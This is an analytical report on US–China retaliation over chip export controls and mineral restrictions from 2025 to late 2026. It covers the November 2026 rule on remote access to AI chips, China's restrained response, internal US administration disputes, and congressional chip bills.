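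On 10 October Trump responded to the Chinese rules by threatening an additional 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on "critical software". He also suggested he might cancel his meeting with Xi. China announced its antitrust investigation of Qualcomm the same day. Stocks lost more than $1.5 trillion in value in two days, according to Bruegel. On 12 October Trump posted that everything would be fine with China. Swanson and Tobin reported in the New York Times that the rules seemed to have surprised his administration.

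The two governments kept talking while they threatened each other. Officials held working-level talks on 13 October, according to RTHK's *China informed US about rare earth measures* (2025), and China's ministry said it had told Washington about the rules before announcing them. On 15 October, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he expected China's licensing system would never take effect.

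When Bessent and He Lifeng met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 October, some observers thought Beijing had made a mistake. In a note quoted by Ma (2025) in *China's rare earth limits may have 'gone too far this time'*, the American investment research firm Yardeni Research saw signs of a Chinese miscalculation. European and Japanese officials had denounced the controls, and the G7 had promised a united front. Without a deal, US tariffs on Chinese goods stood to reach 157%.

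Five days later, Trump and Xi settled the matter in Busan. Bessent said on Fox Business that Washington would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for" a suspension of the rare-earth licensing regime, according to Kharon, a sanctions-research company.

China gave up relatively little in this swap. Some of its October rules had taken effect at once, but most were not due to start until November or December, while the US affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks. In Bloomberg's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi's Strong Hand* (2025), Chris McGuire, who had worked on China and technology at the National Security Council under Biden, called the Chinese rules an attempt to deter any further US controls. He said he did not think Washington had ever answered such an escalation by rolling back its own controls, and he considered doing so a dangerous precedent. He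 also thought a pause on new controls favoured China, because American controls are narrower and need frequent updates to keep working.

McGuire's historical point needs a small qualification, because Washington had already lifted its curbs on chip-design software a few months earlier. Suspending the affiliates rule was still a bigger concession. Washington had imposed the software curbs largely to have something to trade, but it had presented the affiliates rule as a way to close a loophole in its security controls.

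### June 2026: a blacklist for a blacklist

China's responses in June 2026 can be compared because Washington took a chip measure and a different kind of measure within about a week of each other. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance that a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips still covered all overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). In Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and urged it to correct its "wrong practices", but announced no countermeasure. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported lawyers' view that the guidance clarified existing rules more than it added a curb. That may be why Beijing took no further action.

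On 8 June the Pentagon expanded its list of "Chinese military companies", which US officials call the 1260H list after a section of a defence law. The WilmerHale advisory *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) lists Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree among the additions. The Pentagon also restored two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. Beijing had some warning. In February the Pentagon had posted a version with several of the same companies and withdrawn it within minutes without explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

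The list bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with a listed company and, from 30 June 2027, from buying goods or services that the company produces. Other laws add limits, for example on Pentagon contractors that employ a listed company's lobbyists. Being listed does not stop a company from buying American chips. Investors seemed unworried, with Alibaba's American shares down about 1% that afternoon.

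China answered two weeks later, on 22 June. Its Commerce Ministry put ten American companies on its export-control list, and within minutes its Finance Ministry banned government purchases of products made by 46 American companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), no one in any country may now supply the ten companies with dual-use goods of Chinese origin, though exporters can apply for exceptions. The procurement ban exempts American-funded businesses operating in China.

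This time the ministry's spokesperson explicitly said the listings were a response to the expanded Pentagon list, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Most of the ten entities make drones, military vehicles or other defence equipment. Surprisingly, the list also includes MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two companies at the centre of Washington's effort to make magnets without China. The US government is a major shareholder in both, and bought 10% of USA Rare Earth in January 2026 as part of a $1.6 billion investment.

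Two days later the ministry issued a further notice on enforcement. Adamas Intelligence, a minerals research firm, thought it would almost entirely stop the rerouting of Chinese goods through other countries to escape the controls.

Analysts disagreed about how serious the measures were. Seth, in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, called them one of the most significant escalations since Busan, and Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told him they showed how fragile the truce was. *China Hits Back* (2026), by the metals-market information service SMM, warned of higher costs and delays for American rare-earth and defence projects. But Trivium China's *Beijing targets US defense and rare earth firms with new restrictions* (2026) doubted that either rare-earth company relied on Chinese inputs, and expected the controls to affect the drone makers more.

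The evidence better supports the milder reading of China's response. American law already stops companies such as Lockheed Martin from selling weapons to China, so a Chinese ban on government purchases costs them almost nothing. In *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026), Hu Xinyue, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, pointed out that China had spared Nvidia and the other big chipmakers. In the same article, Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University called the response "calibrated" and said China would have found it difficult not to respond at all.

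Trivium China concluded that Beijing was still matching every American action with "an equal and opposite retaliation". But the response matched the American action more closely in form than in severity. The Pentagon had listed some of China's best-known consumer technology companies, along with biotechnology firms, and Arnold & Porter noted that China did not target their American counterparts. The law firm thought Beijing might be trying to avoid a serious escalation.

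The two governments made no deal to end the dispute. Alibaba and WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, sued in American courts to get off the Pentagon list. By July, nobody appeared to have challenged the Chinese measures, and neither government had withdrawn its list. Xi still visited Washington in September.

### Whether the responses grew, quickened or copied Washington's

Between 2022 and October 2025, China's responses to chip restrictions grew from a protest and a trade complaint to licences for graphite, then a ban aimed at one country, and finally rules meant to apply to foreign manufacturers around the world. Its responses since the truce have been much smaller. The August 2026 measures followed the addition of 43 Chinese companies to an American forced-labour list and the ban on imports of Chinese drones, according to Wu and Leung (2026) in *China announces countermeasures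 against Washington, including controls on drone exports*. China chose these narrower measures over ending its suspension of the October 2025 rules. The ministry said it held back because it wanted to keep trade relations stable, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

Washington imposed no chip restriction on the scale of the affiliates rule between the truce and the summer of 2026, so this period doesn't show that China has become less willing to retaliate over chips. Washington also loosened its policy in one respect. The January rule opened a path for exporting the H200 to China, though the administration raised tariffs on chips of that performance at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

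In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to stop selling equipment to several plants of Hua Hong, a major Chinese chipmaker, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). China does not seem to have retaliated, even though its attacks on the MATCH Act suggest that it cares more about chipmaking machines than about finished chips, and Huawei reportedly planned to move part of its AI-chip production to Hua Hong (The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*). Restraint may have been easier because Washington sent letters to individual companies instead of publishing a rule that Beijing had to answer, and because Trump was due in Beijing about three weeks later.

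China has not become faster at responding to US restrictions. It took three days in October 2023, one day in December 2024, ten days in October 2025 and fourteen in June 2026. The October 2025 response consisted of six announcements with technical annexes, and China's national holiday fell during those ten days, so a longer interval does not indicate hesitation. A week without a response to a US rule is therefore weak evidence that China has decided not to respond.

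China has rarely retaliated in kind, because it has no advanced chips to withhold from the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China controls the raw materials in the supply chain, while the United States controls the designs and advanced tools. China has instead copied American legal techniques, including the 50% ownership rule and the rule on foreign-made goods, which Washington had used against Huawei in 2020. China's responses matched US measures more closely in 2026 when the United States acted against military suppliers or drones, areas where China had something comparable to restrict.

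### Tariffs and plans already on the shelf

Only three US chip restrictions came ten days or less before a formal Chinese mineral control. If the timing of the 2023 graphite licences was a coincidence, two cases remain, one under Biden and one under Trump. These are too few cases to support a reliable rule about China's behaviour.

China has also restricted minerals just as quickly in response to tariffs. It restricted tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and some molybdenum products in February 2025 after new US tariffs, and the seven rare earths in April. Before China announced its rare-earth rules in October 2025, Washington had issued the affiliates rule, on 29 September, and details of port fees due to start on 14 October. The two leaders later suspended both. The bargain at Busan shows that each government considered suspending the affiliates rule a fair exchange for suspending the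 rare-earth rules. It doesn't prove that China would have held back its rules if Washington had imposed only the fees.

Some of the measures may have been coming anyway. A 2016 Chinese government plan listed rare earths, tungsten, germanium, gallium, antimony and graphite as minerals in which China had an advantage. SMM regarded the June 2026 listings as a long-planned institutional response. Swanson and Tobin wrote that it was unclear when officials began work on the October 2025 licensing system. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told them that Beijing wanted to show its leverage before Trump and Xi met.

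Chinese officials could hardly have written the whole October package in ten days, most of them a holiday, but a government can prepare a measure for years and wait for a provocation before using it. December 2024 fits that pattern well, as the regulations were ready on the 1st and China announced the ban the day after the American rules. The ownership clause is the best evidence that the October package was a direct reply. China may have had most of the text ready before 29 September, but it published its 50% rule so soon after Washington's that the clause looks like a late and deliberate addition.

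## What happened when Washington imposed new chip restrictions in November 2026?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule that limits how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day but had announced none by 25 November. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, three days before the suspension was due to end. The rule is probably the broadest US chip restriction since the affiliates rule of September 2025, and so the first serious test of the September 2026 warnings.

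### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

For years, US export controls covered selling a chip but not renting out its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese AI developer that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

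Washington had been planning to close this gap for months. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process. Beijing therefore had good reason to expect such a rule, although Morrison Foerster found that some provisions went beyond what people had anticipated.

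Two events in November gave momentum to officials and politicians who wanted tighter restrictions, according to The Straits Times. The Republicans lost the midterm elections, and Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Stanciuc reports that they also suspect the former executive of spying for China. Neither suspicion is proven, but the affair mattered for policy because Huang was the industry's best-known critic of chip controls.

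### What the rule requires

The main provision requires a licence to export or re-export chips destined for a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a Chinese company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this applies wherever the data centre is. It covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or any country in Group D:5, which includes China. Officials will judge applications case by case.

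AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is roughly its effect, but legally the licence is for the chips, and a chip that stays in the United States needs no export licence. This is probably why Chinese companies can still rent capacity in American data centres, an exception that Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, citing Bloomberg.

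The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would reach the threshold. A small company needs far fewer chips to run a chatbot, but developers train the largest models on tens of thousands.

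Operators can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company in Japan rents H200s to one Chinese customer:

| Chips rented to the customer | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
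|---|---|---|
| 500 at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 at one site and 400 at another, not linked | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | No |
| The same two sites, linked | 14.2 million | Yes |
| The same linked sites, used only for an online shop's recommendations | 14.2 million | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. It made no exception for chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

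A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers and passes the threshold. Those already doing so when the rule appeared must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that must keep buying new American chips. Morrison Foerster says the bureau also made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, so some operators may worry about their past business too.

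A second licence requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on to China. It does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would apparently need the first licence if it rented enough of the chips to a Chinese customer.

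The commerce secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The bureau also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export-control system, and that it could put the companies involved on the Entity List.

The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Under earlier rules, companies that manufacture or package such a chip must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is from a country subject to licence requirements. Beijing seems to object most to restrictions that slow its own chip production, so this less noticed provision could matter to it as much as the limits on renting.

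The bureau issued these measures as an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials have considered public comments. The rule came into force on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. It also formally repealed the Biden administration's plan to require licences for AI chip exports to most of the world, which Washington had never enforced.

### How much computing power is at stake

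Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Another 7% would come from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. If both estimates are right, the rule could cut off up to about two-fifths of the total, mostly through the limits on renting rather than the new licences for the five countries.

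The actual loss will probably be smaller. Chinese companies can still rent computing power from several unconnected providers, staying below the threshold with each, which would be enough to run many finished models. This would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects a similar split, with Chinese developers training models at home and running them overseas. They would then need more chips inside China, where supply is already short.

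SemiAnalysis also estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. This suggests that smuggling matters, but the estimate cannot be compared directly with the Institute for Progress's 7%, which is a share of future computing power rather than a quantity of chips. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. If that figure is right, the rule began to affect the market well before the licence deadline. The figure doesn't show how the loss was split between Chinese customers and the foreign companies that had hoped to serve them.

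### From the protest to the minerals renewal

China's Foreign Ministry responded first, on 17 November. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries and said China would take unspecified "necessary steps" to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry went further that evening, saying that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and disrupted the global chip supply chain. The ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and said that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried the same statement in English.

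This statement was stronger than the ministry's protest in June over the US guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the threat's condition was vague. If it meant that Washington must not put the rule into effect, the United States failed to meet it on 19 November. If it meant that Washington must not enforce the rule harshly or add to it, China could wait months before deciding whether to retaliate. In August, the ministry had also threatened further measures if Washington introduced more restrictions, so by November it had made two such threats without acting on the latest US rule.

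The claim about a consensus between the presidents is hard to check. The published terms of the truce do not rule out new chip restrictions, but Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals to the United States. Both Chinese ministries seem to read the truce this broadly. American officials also had a complaint under this bargain, that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

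Xi hosted Trump at the APEC gathering in Shenzhen that week, their third meeting of the year. The two governments were also due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. The Straits Times reported that the leaders showed personal rapport at the summit. The rule still took effect on schedule. Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, and the company did.

On 24 November China renewed the suspension of its minerals ban. The suspension was due to expire on the 27th, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. China had imposed the ban over an earlier round of US chip restrictions, so the reason for its return would have been clear.

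Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it had agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets. It was Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017 and helped China meet a pledge from the May summit. The Straits Times found no evidence connecting the order, the minerals renewal and Huang's return. An aircraft purchase of this size takes a long time to negotiate, so the order is weak evidence of Beijing's view of the chip rule, although nobody stopped the purchase.

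### Why China held back

Of the several reasons analysts have suggested, the best supported is that Beijing wanted to see how Washington would enforce the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted to do. He said the response would depend on the harm to Chinese interests, especially those of Chinese companies, and that China had "many options". Zhou was not announcing official policy, but his remarks fit the ministry's conditional threat.

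They also fit the rule itself. Since officials judge applications case by case, they could approve most of them or almost none, and no outsider could know which in November. The weakness of this explanation is that Beijing must make other decisions before it can learn much about enforcement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Florida |
| 21 December 2026 | Grace period ends for chips already on their way when the rule took effect |
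| 10 January 2027 | Main suspensions under the truce end |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese customers must have a licence |

The truce comes up for renewal more than five weeks before the licence deadline. If Beijing really wants to judge the rule by its effects, it has a reason to seek another short extension in January. Without one, it will have to rely mostly on early licensing decisions and complaints from Chinese companies.

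Another explanation is that Xi prefers to settle disputes directly with Trump. The Straits Times thinks he is counting on their relationship to preserve the truce. Zhou offered a polite way to separate Trump from the rule by saying Beijing recognised that different US agencies had "different practices". But the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Scott Bessent, who negotiated the truce, runs the Treasury, and the council advises the president. Chinese officials are unlikely to believe a minor agency acted alone, though they may find it useful to talk as if one had.

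China has retaliated shortly before a summit in the past. In October 2025, it announced its largest package of mineral controls three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Busan. This time Xi was the host, and the US rule appeared only days before Trump arrived. A countermeasure that week could have spoiled a summit Beijing wanted to go well. This helps explain China's silence before the Shenzhen summit, but it explains the silence in the days afterward less well.

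Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm. Observers widely expect him to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. He is still purging senior officials, and on 24 November the authorities opened an investigation of a fourth Politburo member in the current cycle. The Straits Times presents the congress as an added incentive for stable relations with Washington. It probably is, but China retaliated in June and August 2026, when the congress was already approaching. The congress therefore better explains why China's measures have been small than why it took none in November.

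The most disputed explanation concerns Huang. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called his return "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology to China. Wilder thought Beijing had probably already planned the minerals renewal, but might have announced it several days early to send Trump a message.

Zhao Minghao, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, disagreed. He said Beijing was preserving the truce and stopping the AI dispute from spreading, rather than rewarding Huang's return. He added that China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip restriction went further.

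Zhao's account explains more of what happened. China had agreed in September to extend the truce, and it renewed most of its other suspensions on 9 November, a week before the rule came out. Renewing the minerals suspension completed that process. The announcement came three days before the deadline, which is weak evidence that China meant to send a message, though the earlier renewal came only one day before its deadline. Huang's return may still have reassured Beijing about Trump's intentions, but it did not change the rule, and Huang, though he favours exports, cannot issue licences.

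### The September warnings after the rule

The episode partly supports the warnings. China treated a chip restriction as a breach of the leaders' understanding and explicitly threatened countermeasures, which it had not done over the guidance of 31 May. Analysts who thought Beijing had largely lost interest in chip restrictions would have expected a milder protest. But nobody had reported a material countermeasure by 25 November, and China had passed up the easiest one available.

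Nine days is too short to tell whether China will retaliate, since it took longer than that to respond to both the affiliates rule and the Pentagon blacklist. The minerals renewal is better evidence of restraint than the silence, because Beijing had to decide by a fixed date and chose to preserve the truce. But it committed only until January. It could also have slowed individual export licences without announcing it, and a slowdown that began after 16 November might not show up in trade figures for weeks.

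The outcome also fits Trivium China's view in May that Beijing would tolerate US controls unless Washington dramatically escalated them overnight. The November rule was a large step, but the press had reported on it beforehand and existing data centres had three months to comply. The affiliates rule had surprised Beijing and applied at once to thousands of companies. This difference may partly explain why China responded differently in 2025 and 2026. It also suggests that the size of a restriction alone is a poor guide to retaliation, because how suddenly it takes effect also matters.

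It might be hard to tell what prompted a later Chinese measure. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs shortly before the truce expires. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that total tariffs would stay within the agreed levels. If China still let its suspensions lapse in January, it could be responding to the tariffs, the chip rule or both.

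## How far does the risk of retaliation restrain US export controls?

The risk of Chinese retaliation has restrained the United States most in blacklisting Chinese companies. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had gone more than a year without adding a company to its Entity List, and people familiar with its decisions said officials wanted to avoid escalating the trade war. The risk did not stop the remote-access rule, and it seems to have even less influence on Congress, whose leaders agreed by early December to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill.

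### What Washington suspended or delayed

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of the risk of retaliation restraining US export controls, because Bessent said publicly that Washington suspended it in return for relief from China's rare-earth licensing. Most of the other evidence comes from anonymous officials.

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had been trying to avoid new listings since late 2025, according to a Chinese account of the Reuters report behind that story, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*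 (齐, 2026). It also cites Philip Luck of CSIS, who said the Entity List had not gone so long without an addition in over ten years.

This kind of restraint is easy to hide because a listing takes effect only when the Commerce Department publishes it. The committee decides which companies belong on the Entity List, but the department can block a listing by not publishing it, without overruling the committee or announcing a concession to China. When Reuters asked about the delay, the bureau replied only that it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List.

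Some American analysts blamed a wider inability to act or write new rules. That may be part of the explanation, but the committee had already approved these companies, and the administration still took other measures against China. In June 2026 the Pentagon put CXMT back on its list of Chinese military companies, but the Commerce Department still did not add it to the Entity List, which would have hurt the company more.

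Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal", if the report was true. Five days later China still retaliated over the Pentagon's list, so delaying the DeepSeek blacklisting did not protect Washington from retaliation over a separate blacklist.

### Other reasons for allowing chip sales

The decision to license Nvidia's H200 is much weaker evidence that Washington feared retaliation. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so offering it was a poor way to keep China exporting minerals. The administration also had at least three other reasons to allow the sales.

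Nvidia's influence was another restraint on export controls. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as perhaps Washington's strongest advocate of selling AI hardware to China, and Trump had cultivated a personal relationship with him. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

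Another reason was money. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, he said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The third reason was a belief that sales would keep China dependent. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

The sales have done little to advance any of these aims so far. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there, though Faisal reports that it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

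The remote-access rule, by contrast, suggests that the risk of retaliation does not always prevent new controls. US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when they announced it, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). They evidently saw the risk and accepted it. The election results and the scandal over Huang had just strengthened supporters of tighter limits, which made doing nothing politically riskier.

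Washington then signalled that it would go no further for now. On 20 November, after returning from Asia with Trump, Bessent said no more restrictions were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026; PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The statement may have reassured Beijing, but it also suited Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether the risk of retaliation or Nvidia's interests mattered more.

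### The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick

The administration's disagreement became public in November 2026, over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in Axios that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on the Thursday after the midterm elections and asked why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Lutnick said he would look into it. The reporters' sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts to act against the company because he worried about escalating the trade war.

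The Commerce Department denied that the two men had any such conversation, but Bessent confirmed the underlying disagreement on CNBC on 13 November. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but "Commerce has the pen". He did not deny reports of tension with Lutnick (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

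Fear of Chinese retaliation is only one possible reason for the delay. Curi and Caputo cite a New York Times report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Listing one company in Singapore would have been a small step compared with the Pentagon's list, so Nvidia's intervention is at least as plausible an explanation. The sources may also not be neutral, since Bessent and Lutnick both sought the job of Treasury secretary in 2024 and have since clashed over trade.

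The wider argument was about how much to limit China's access to advanced chips. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) relays a New York Times account of who stood where:

| Official | What they wanted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Megaspeed on the Entity List, but no further limits on older Nvidia chips | His own statements |
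| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | A softer approach to limits on AI chips, and no listing of Megaspeed | Anonymous sources |
| Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce | To leave the Megaspeed decision to Lutnick | Anonymous sources |
| Marco Rubio, State Department and national security adviser | Broader limits on AI chips, and action on Megaspeed, about which he had drafted a memo | Anonymous sources, and Bessent on the State Department's position |
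| Jamieson Greer, US Trade Representative | Broader limits on AI chips, and Megaspeed on the Entity List | Anonymous sources, and Bessent on his office's position |
| Most National Security Council staff | Broader limits on AI chips | Anonymous sources |

Bessent negotiated the truce and has reason to protect it, yet he pressed for action against a suspected smuggler. He apparently saw more risk in new limits on legal sales than in enforcing existing ones.

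The dispute also shows that much of the restraint depended on who controlled the process. Lutnick's department could hold up a listing because it publishes the Entity List. It had less control over the remote-access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Restraint that depends on one department could end quickly if the White House takes over its decisions or Lutnick leaves.

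Trump could also withdraw the new restrictions or trade them for something from Xi. Advocates of a tougher policy worried before the Shenzhen summit that he would, though IANS points out that their worry doesn't show he intended to. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the Times that Trump often suffers from "his belief that he can get the deal nobody else can get".

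### What Congress can do regardless of the truce

The truce is an agreement between two governments' executives, and Congress never voted on it. It can pass new chip restrictions whenever it has the votes, and the president needs its consent to repeal them. Its chosen vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Three bills are due to go into this year's version:

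| Bill | Leading sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks, Republican | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits remote access through foreign data centres, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Republican | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad, and reports from exporters when chips go astray |
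| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Gives allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking machines, then applies US controls to their companies |

All three have support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

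On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported the chip measures for the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this "a significant endorsement". Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that leaders might release the final package within days. As of 4 December neither chamber had voted on it. Trump could still press for changes or veto it, although Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

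Most of the technology industry opposes the bills. In September a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to leave out the tracking requirement, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American technology. Anthropic was the main exception to the industry's campaign, according to Roll Call. Nvidia's position has become less clear. At a hearing on 3 December Banks asked Huang why he now seemed to support a bill his company had fought. That week Nvidia also announced that companies abroad that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for US audits.

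Congress is also pressing the administration to enforce existing rules. In July Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, used a statutory power to demand information about enforcement, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Banks discussed the December hearing in PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) and accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings.

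The Overwatch Act would affect negotiations with China more than current chip sales. Washington now licenses the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, case by case. Before the Busan meeting, Trump had said he would discuss selling China the B30A, a Blackwell chip. The act would rule out that offer until at least mid-2028. Its section on remote access could also make it harder for him to trade away the November rule.

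Beijing has condemned the bills without naming a countermeasure. When senators agreed in July to add them to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He also objected to adding "negative content about China" to the defence bill, though he acknowledged that it was a domestic US matter.

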